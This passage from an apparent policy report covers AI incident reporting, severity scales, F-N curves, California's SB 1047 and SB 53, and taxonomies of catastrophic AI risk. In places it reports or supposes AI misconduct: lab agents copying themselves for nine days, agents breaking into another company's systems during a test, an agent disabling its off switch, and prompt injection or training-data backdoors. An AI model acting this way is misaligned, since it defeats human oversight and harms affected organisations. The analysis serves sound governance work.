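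Even once Article 73 fully applies, it would probably cover neither of the two cases if they happened in the EU. The Act mostly leaves motor vehicles to existing vehicle law, as Mondaq explains, so a crash like the one in Tempe would meet the definition but not trigger the Article 73 reporting duty. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, though its developer might have to report a death under Article 55. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not deal with that duty.

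*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance has another weakness, because it assumes one system and one occurrence, whereas harm can build up over many events or arise between systems. One of its examples is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any agreement between the sellers. Weeks of conversation with a chatbot raise a related difficulty, because each reply may look tolerable by itself, leaving no particular moment at which the system malfunctioned.

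### Severity codes in the AI Incident Database

Outside the law, the best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses that people submit, mostly from news reports. It held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Agarwal and Nene compared its basic fields with those of another large collection, AIAAIC, and found that neither had a field for severity.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that adds such ratings. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm, using only structured information about the harms because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool's Harm Severity Scale has ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. Mylius does not claim that a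 score means the same in every category, so a physical-harm score cannot be compared with the same score for privacy.

The ratings are provisional. Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents were rated one or two points away from what a person would give, and some differed by more. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in those that use numbers. Deaths can be counted, so they should be among the easier harms to rate if the reports agree on whether AI was involved.

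Abraham and colleagues tried to weight self-driving incidents by severity using a field called "NatSec Overall Impact" rather than Mylius's physical-harm scores. They gave a weight to each level of this field, in which analysts judge an incident's implications for national security.

| Level | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

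None of the 75 incidents was in the top level, even though people had died in some of them. Abraham and colleagues name the Tempe crash and a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Both ranked below the three "substantial" incidents, which included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

That may be defensible in a field about national security, but it makes the field a poor measure of physical harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend an established scale such as KABCO for future reporting. The total weight of the 75 incidents is 180 (33 × 1 + 39 × 3 + 3 × 10). If the two fatal crashes were coded as minor, recoding them as "severe" would add 94, raising the total by about half.

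Better codes would not change which incidents enter the database, since journalists cover some crashes and ignore others. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database with the collisions that companies had to report to California. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When Cruise, a robotaxi company, stopped operating in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to nearly zero, but incidents in the database rose because of the publicity.

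### Many deaths in one event

Neither KABCO nor the severity ratings that carmakers use have a grade above a single death. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites need to distinguish one death from hundreds, and many use a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the expected number of events per year that kill at least N people.

Suppose that a chemical plant has three possible accidents. One kills a single person and has a frequency of 1 in 100 a year. Another kills 10 people, at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the third kills 100, at 1 in 10,000 a year. To find F, add up the frequencies of all accidents that are at least as deadly as N:

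F(1) = 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0111

F(10) = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

F(100) = 0.0001

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a limit for such curves in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example is below the limit, because only its worst accident kills that many people, and that accident has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. The plant's owner must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

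HSE's criterion is a single point, so analysts who want a limit for other death tolls have to draw a line through it. One common choice is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths:

F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

The limit for 500 deaths is then 1 in 50,000 a year. For hazardous sites, the Netherlands has long used a steeper guideline of 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for 100. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less frequent, which builds in extra aversion to large accidents.

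An F-N curve depends on what counts as one event. If a flaw in a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 cities, the curve would show 60 events with one death each, even though they shared a cause. California's SB 53, which counts casualties only within a single incident, would also treat them separately. The OECD's wording is more flexible because it allows an incident to be a series of events.

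### Sixty deaths, or a small chance of 60,000

Imagine two AI risks. One causes 60 separate deaths every year. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 60,000 people at once. The expected number of deaths is the same:

60 × 1 = 0.001 × 60,000 = 60

Over 50 years, the first risk kills 3,000 people, while the second probably kills nobody because the accident has only about a 5 per cent chance of happening in that time.

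If HSE's criterion applied to AI, the second risk would fail it, because 1 in 1,000 a year is five times the limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths. The criterion would not cover the first risk, which never kills 50 people at once. If the proportional line is extended to both cases, each risk exceeds its limit by the same factor of 6,000. On a line as steep as the Dutch one, the factor for the second risk is 60,000 times the factor for the first. Disagreeing about whether large accidents deserve extra weight therefore amounts to disagreeing about the slope.

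One reason to give them extra weight is the strain on hospitals, which can cause further deaths among patients not involved in the accident. The region may also lose the people it needs to recover.

The large accident also leaves less opportunity to learn, because all the victims die before anybody can use the lesson. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber stopped its tests, and other companies could study the causes before more people died. With 60 separate deaths a year, a competent regulator might prevent many of the later ones.

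The main objection to giving deaths in disasters extra weight is that each victim loses a life either way. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two measures, one that would prevent 50 separate deaths a year and one that would reduce the expected deaths from a disaster by 30 a year. If the regulator counts deaths in disasters double, it will value the second measure at 60 deaths and choose it, and on average 20 more people will die each year than under the first.

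Opponents of extra weight can also accept much of the case for it. If a disaster would cause further deaths in hospitals, an analyst can add them to the 60,000, and if regulators learn from separate deaths, the forecast for the first risk should fall over time. A higher weight would then count these effects twice. This seems right in principle, but somebody has to estimate the effects. For an unprecedented accident the estimates may be little better than guesses, in which case extra weight is a crude allowance for what the analyst has left out.

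Uncertainty about the probability matters too. The 60 deaths a year come from a count, but the 1 in 1,000 probability would be a judgement. If experts consider 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally plausible, the average probability is about 1 in 200. The expected number of deaths is then about 300 a year, five times that of the first risk, without any extra weight for large accidents. Nearly all of that figure comes from the pessimistic estimate, so its reliability depends on how strong the reasons are for believing that 1 in 100 might be correct.

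## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the case for a separate class

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated the most expensive AI models regardless of what people used them for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The dispute raised most of the arguments for and against putting the most capable AI in a separate class.

### What the bill covered

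The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the computing power for them cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

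*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, estimated that the most advanced models at the time used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. The bill was therefore mainly about later, larger models.

The cost test mattered because computing power gets cheaper. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. If prices halve, the same training costs $50 million, and a developer can use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applies. This protects smaller companies, but a dangerous type of model could drop out of the class just because prices fell. The committee noted that the legislature might then have to change the law.

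The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm" that a covered model caused or materially enabled. Four kinds of harm qualified:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a person
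- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Under SB 1047, harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", whereas its successor, SB 53, sets a threshold of 50 casualties.

This definition sorts harms by cause as well as by size. The invented dosing tool's faulty update killed 300 patients overnight, but no weapon or cyberattack was involved. The deaths would count only if the tool's conduct would amount to something like gross negligence in a person, or if a court applied the open-ended last item.

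A second category, the "artificial intelligence safety incident", covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request. The invented laboratory event, in which agents copied themselves for nine days, might well have qualified even though nobody was hurt.

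Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. If the finished model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it and could have used it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

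### Newsom's objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored where a system is deployed and whether it makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said the bill would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

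The complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. The bill placed its safety duties on the developer of a covered model, so a shop that used the model to write adverts would have had none. But the developer would have had the same duties even if every customer had used the model only for adverts.

Newsom's two objections also call for different remedies. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted a future bill to cover only AI deployed in high-risk environments for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Like SB 1047, such a law would not cover a small model that helped someone make a weapon at home. The Office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener added that companies' voluntary safety commitments are unenforceable.

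When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he asked for rules with a better basis in evidence. The experts he then convened included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not abandon the bill's main test, a training compute threshold. According to Inside Global Tech, the group thought such thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers.

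### Arguments for a separate class

Much of the case for a separate class predates the bill. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained why sector-specific rules would leave some severe risks uncovered. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing models for dangerous abilities regardless of their intended use.

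Anderljung and colleagues begin by observing that a model's abilities can surprise its developer. As developers add data and compute, the average error on the training task falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, though they dispute how to interpret it. Other abilities appear after release. For example, users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Access to a calculator or a search engine can also add abilities without changing the model. A sector regulator grades a product by its stated purpose, which cannot account for abilities that nobody has discovered yet.

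Another argument concerns models that serve many sectors at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages that the system reads, or plant training data that makes it malfunction when it later receives a signal. Many of the products built on it could then fail at the same time, even if the model had no special ability to cause a catastrophe.

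Suppose 1,000 organisations each use an AI tool with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 10 million. If every tool uses the same model and all the failures come from that model, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and when that happens all 1,000 organisations fail together. The average number of failures is one a year in both cases, so a regulator who sees only a few of the organisations could easily miss the difference.

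Harm can also arise before anybody deploys a model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a thief can steal a model before its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. They also imagine a company using a model with unwanted goals to help build its successors or to monitor the company's security. Aviation and medical regulators mostly act when a manufacturer wants to put a product into service, which would be too late in these cases.

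Misuse is a separate problem for sector schemes because criminals don't declare what they plan to do with a model. Most schemes would give a low grade to a chatbot that tutors schoolchildren in chemistry, even if the underlying model could help somebody make a nerve agent. Shevlane and colleagues propose instead treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. They would also keep grades for uses, since the danger of a setting is separate from the danger of a model.

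No sector regulator is responsible for all of this. A medical regulator has little reason to test whether a diagnostic tool can attack a power station, and an electricity regulator has no reason to examine the tool. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee this class of models.

Finally, some harms are irreversible. Within a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A company can't recall every copy of a file the way a carmaker recalls faulty cars. Sector regulators have learned a great deal from accidents, but this works badly if the first accident is the release of something that can't be withdrawn. Opponents can make a similar argument, because badly designed rules can also be hard to undo.

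### Objections and replies

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes Newsom's point about deployment more fully. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects depended on how people and organisations adopted them. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Defences such as spam filters and bank checks have more of that context. On this view, regulators should concentrate on where people use AI.

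Anderljung and colleagues agree that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development. They still want rules for developers because downstream checks reach only some users, and criminals and hostile governments are the least likely to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive, if a model has one, comes from training, and that customers can rarely detect or fix it. Regulating only at the point of use would also make little sense if the model might defraud the user.

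Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for models. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. They think a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advert. But the fault lies mostly in how HB 1709 defined a decision. The FAA also grades functions by their effects, yet it requires very little of the makers of passenger entertainment screens.

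Koonin (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, regards rules for domestic uses of AI as broadly feasible and already under way, but argues that problems such as verification make the global development of frontier models much harder to regulate. His argument is a reason not to expect too much from a separate class, although he also treats frontier development as a separate subject for regulation.

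The objection that compute is a poor proxy for danger applied directly to SB 1047. The bill's threshold for fine-tuning was 30 per cent of its main compute threshold, yet the Assembly committee cited figures suggesting that a model's behaviour can change after vastly less training. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to OpenAI, behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee took to be roughly 200,000 tokens:

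200,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000015

This is about one part in 65 million. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, but it suggests that someone could alter a model in important ways without approaching the threshold. The original developer would have remained responsible for such copies, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee their safety.

Regulators once had good reasons to rely on compute. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, developers used to improve models mainly by making the first stage of training larger, so regulators could track the scarce chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. This became harder once developers began to get large improvements from later training and from using more computing power when models run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention systems in which dozens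 or hundreds of small models work together. Such a system could be as dangerous as a large model even if none of its models crossed the threshold.

Even so, the alternatives have problems too. If legislators defined the class by dangerous abilities, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends compute on much the same grounds as *Training Compute Thresholds* and adds that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. The Institute for Law & AI expects every such threshold to become obsolete and wants lawmakers to make updating easy. For now, it prefers compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

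SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to update its compute thresholds by regulation. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that under SB 53, the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. If compute is a bad proxy for risk, that is a reason to move the boundary of the class, perhaps often, but models near the boundary may still need special treatment.

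Other critics worry that a category for speculative disasters draws effort away from harms that people already suffer. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned disinformation, risks to privacy and lost jobs, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. SB 1047 would not have addressed most of these risks, and it probably would not have covered an individual suicide linked to a chatbot.

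Anderljung and colleagues reply that rules for frontier models should complement urgent action on existing systems. That is reasonable, but legislators' time is limited and governments have few AI experts. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of responding AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the concern was common among researchers, but they were judging systems that did not yet exist, so such surveys don't settle whether the large risks deserve a share of legislators' time.

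Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models from the frontier class, even dangerous ones. In one case, researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues think targeted laws suit such systems better because the developer intends or at least foresees the harm. This partly answers Newsom's point about specialised models.

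It doesn't address small general-purpose models or agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that compute thresholds cannot account for agents and propose criteria based on autonomy, deployment context and tool use. They also want reports from companies throughout the supply chain, because a developer that publishes a model's weights may never see what goes wrong.

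These criteria describe the danger of an agent better than compute does, but they are harder to apply in advance. A user can connect the same model to a calendar one day and a company's payment system the next. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that about half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. No authority could examine them all. A scheme with these criteria would probably have to rely on general duties and incident reports for agents, and keep detailed testing for the relatively few models they run on.

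### Classifying the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of models or uses. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one, though the sum is only an illustration. They compare AI companies with banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and can become unsafe overnight if the company's procedures fail. Regulating products one by one makes more sense for medicines, because a batch that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

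A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define "new", which is awkward because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. A law that regulates developers could instead require them to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in their systems, and also before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

A developer that spends $2.4 billion a year could try to avoid the threshold by splitting the spending among three subsidiaries, each reporting $800 million. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat connected companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers.

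Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues cite an early example of how cheaply abilities can spread, in which Stanford researchers spent less than $600 in 2023 fine-tuning LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They recommend investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks.

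A law can also combine the units. For example, any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations could face rules about all its risky activities, including those that involve other models. SB 53 combines them differently, applying its fullest duties to developers that use an extraordinarily large amount of compute and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawfare describes another design, under consideration by the US executive branch, in which every frontier developer would be legally bound by the rules of a self-regulatory body. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would be stifling.

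Regulating developers is a way of treating advanced AI separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject classifying AI mainly by model, but they agree with SB 1047's supporters that frontier development needs its own rules.

### What the events of 2025 and 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security evaluation. Matias and Zhang attribute the incident to insufficient safeguards around the test, and report that other developers then found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The incident strengthens the argument about harm before deployment, because there was no finished product for a sector regulator to grade and the failure lay largely in how OpenAI ran the test.

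The incident is weaker evidence that dangerous abilities come as a surprise. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already listed finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities among the abilities to test for, along with breaking out of a model's local environment. The companies failed mainly to anticipate when and where their systems would use such abilities. So it may be possible to list the main hazards of general-purpose models after all, at least as broad abilities, even if nobody can list every way a model might use them.

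In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the break-in. Although the worm was a demonstration and not a criminal attack, it supports Newsom's warning about smaller models, except that the danger came from openly available models rather than specialised ones. It also makes a compute threshold look less adequate as the only boundary.

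The objection that these risks are speculative has weakened somewhat. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) on carrying out California's law, describes once-hypothetical risks as documented concerns, citing models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These cases are serious, but they don't show that a model can help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, so that part of SB 1047's definition still relies more on forecasts and tests than on incidents. Singer and colleagues accept that acting too early can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave people exposed. They favour laws that require developers to produce evidence officials can check.

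Governments have begun to oversee the class. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that three states have laws on frontier safety frameworks. It also claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, the United States already treats these models separately, but developers cannot look up where the boundary lies.

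| Argument for a separate class | Effect of events in 2025 and 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities appear unexpectedly | Slightly stronger | A separate class, because no sector tests for abilities unrelated to its own products |
| Many sectors share one model | Little direct evidence, but wider use increases the exposure | Better sector rules, if regulators share information about suppliers |
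| Harm can precede deployment | Much stronger | A separate class, preferably of developers |
| Misuse has no intended purpose | Stronger, and true of small models too | A separate class for the most capable models, plus better defences for likely targets |
| No sector regulator is responsible | Weaker where states have passed laws | Either, since a legislature can give the job to a new or an existing agency |
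| Some harms are irreversible | Stronger for openly available models | Early action, whichever unit the law uses |

Shared models do not justify a new class, although a fault that affects hospitals and banks at once may look like the clearest case for one. The danger comes from how many organisations depend on the model. A modest model in half the country's hospitals could cause more trouble of this kind than a far more capable one that only its developer uses. Medical and banking regulators could require companies to name their model suppliers, then compare the lists and plan for a shared failure. Agencies that rarely work together would have to cooperate, and one of them would have to keep the combined list.

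## Research taxonomies of catastrophic and societal harm

SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm, and critics complained about what it left out. Researchers have drawn up many longer lists. They mostly agree on which dangers to include, but some group them by cause, others by who is accountable or by the kind of damage.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The study of global catastrophes began well before the current concern about AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), a collection of essays on dangers such as pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war, sets no precise threshold for a global catastrophe. It includes events that kill 10 million people or do $10 trillion of economic damage, excludes those that kill 10,000 people or do $10 billion of damage, and leaves the cases in between vague.

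*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "existential risk" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including extinction and a permanent dystopia. Chin similarly describes existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk.

COVID-19 probably killed more than 10 million people, which makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, but not an existential one, because humanity recovered. A world government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove could be an existential catastrophe before it had killed many people. A threshold based only on deaths would exclude that case, but Chin's definition of catastrophic risk allows for it by including severe disruption of the global social and political order.

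### Sorting by cause

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks into four groups by their source:

- **Malicious use**: people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, for example by designing a pathogen. Their proposed remedies include restricting access to the most dangerous models.
- **AI race**: competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, even though this is in nobody's interest. The remedies include regulation and international coordination.
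- **Organizational risks**: accidents happen because organisations are complex and careless, as at Chernobyl. Audits and several layers of defence would help.
- **Rogue AIs**: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are. This group depends most on technical research.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use is intentionally causing harm with AI, and malfunctions are cases where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use of AI. The report puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability.

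The three-part scheme has no category for the AI race. That makes sense if a race is a reason companies take risks rather than a harm in itself. But a government might still want a category for it, because the same competitive pressure can lead to many different accidents.

"Malfunction" is an odd word for loss of control. Chin distinguishes models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people don't want. The hypothetical dosing tool that overstated doses is an example of the first kind. An agent that disables its own off switch to finish a task is an example of the second, and a test that only looks for mistakes in its work might not reveal the problem.

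The 2026 report discusses only two systemic risks, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The writers narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omissions do not imply that the other harms are minor.

### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from a harm to society and ask up to five questions about the people who created the technology:

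1. Is one unified group, such as a company, mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
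5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

In one Type 3 story, a tool drafts emails and explains each draft to the user. Users send more of its drafts when the explanations make them nervous about offending someone, and the tool learns from this. After some years, a large part of the population has become anxious and secretive. The company wanted to help its users, but it measured how much they used the tool instead of how they felt.

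Because each question has a yes or no answer, every societal harm has a place in the scheme. Critch and Russell point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be just as complete. They chose to sort by accountability instead because it helps to show where risks might emerge and which policies could work.

The scheme handles misuse by outsiders awkwardly. Suppose a terrorist uses a company's chatbot to plan an attack. Type 5 covers criminals who create AI to do harm, but the terrorist did not create the chatbot, and the company did not want an attack. The attack is Type 4 if the company foresaw a substantial risk and released the chatbot anyway, and Type 3 if it did not foresee one. The classification depends on what people inside the company expected, which outsiders may learn only from internal emails years later, if at all. Hendrycks and colleagues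 would call the attack malicious use in either case.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell also do not consider how many people take part in causing a catastrophe. The number matters for prevention because the police are more likely to discover a plot by 200 people than one person's plan.

### Sorting by the kind of damage

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, wanted to know what academics mean by systemic risk from AI. They took their definition from the EU AI Act, which uses the term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, the term usually means the risk that a whole financial system could collapse because its parts are connected.

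"A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI" is based on a search of three academic databases for phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm". Three researchers screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and kept 86. The paper derives 13 categories of risk from these: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of risk, including opaque AI networks, the speed at which systems operate, unclear responsibility, and harms that are hard to notice.

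Some categories overlap because they are different kinds of thing. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, so a permanent loss of democracy belongs under both "irreversible change" and "democracy". "Governance" covers failures of regulation, which usually do damage by allowing other harms. Uuk and colleagues present the list as a first version, based on a rapid review. They record what the literature describes without judging whether it is plausible, so a category's inclusion shows only that academics have written about it.

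### Keeping cause and domain apart

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have tried to combine the many existing schemes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of AI risks. The database's 2025 version held 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, and a later count was 1,725 risks from 74.

Slattery and colleagues classify every risk twice because they could not fit everything into one list. For example, "diffusion of responsibility" describes how a harm comes about, while "noisy training data" describes a specific hazard, and neither category is a subdivision of the other.

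The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by who or what causes it (a human or an AI), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each of these has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy groups risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains.

Suppose two banks' loan models unfairly reject applicants from one ethnic group. One bank intended this, and the other trained its model on old, biased decisions. Both cases belong to the unfair discrimination subdomain, but they differ in intent. A prosecutor might care mostly about intent, while a rejected applicant might not care about it at all. The database can serve both because it labels subdomain and intent separately.

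| Causal factor | Share of the risks in the database |
|---|---|
| Cause | AI 41%, human 39%, other 20% |
| Intent | Unintentional 35%, intentional 34%, other 31% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

These percentages count how often documents mention a type of risk, so they show what researchers have looked at, not how often the harm happens. Only 13 per cent of the risks arise before deployment, although several arguments for classifying advanced AI separately concern that stage. The average document mentions only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none mentions more than 19.

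### A trading failure under four taxonomies

Critch and Russell use the 2010 "flash crash" as their real-world example of diffused responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage.

In a worse hypothetical case, forty investment firms use trading agents that run on the same general-purpose model. One morning a false report appears that a large bank cannot pay its debts. Every agent follows its instructions, selling the bank's shares and then, as prices fall, similar shares to limit its losses. Within 20 minutes the market has lost $900 billion. Exchanges halt trading, but three funds can no longer repay their loans. A bank that lent to them fails, and hundreds of companies cannot pay their staff.

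| Taxonomy | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, if firms removed human checks to trade faster | Organizational risk, if the cause was careless testing |
| Critch and Russell | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Type 3 or 4, if the model's developer counts as the accountable creator |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systemic risk | Malfunction, if the agents should have recognised the report as false |
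| Uuk and colleagues | Economy | Security as well, if a hostile state planted the report |

If somebody planted the false report to make money, the event would also involve malicious use in both taxonomies that have that category. Critch and Russell would still classify it the same way, because their classification depends on the people who created the trading agents, not on the person who deceived them.

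To classify the event under Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy, an investigator would need to know why the firms had no human checks. Competition and carelessness are hard to separate here, because a firm may skip a test to keep up with its rivals. Under Uuk and colleagues' categories, the investigator could classify the event on the first day, because "economy" expressly includes instability in the financial system, but a regulator couldn't tell from that label what to fix.

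The crash fits the general description of a systemic risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the harm came from many firms using AI at once, but neither of the topics in the report's chapter on systemic risks concerns finance. It fits more exactly in the MIT repository's subdomain for multi-agent risks, which includes failures that cascade from one system to others, though only 5 per cent of the documents in the database discuss such risks.

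Chin explains that in a complex system whose parts are tightly connected, small disturbances can combine into a disaster even when each part appears to work as intended. An inspector could therefore visit all 40 firms, find nothing wrong, and miss this kind of failure. The useful safeguards would act on the connections, such as an automatic trading halt or a limit on how many large firms can depend on one model.

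### How experts rank the risks

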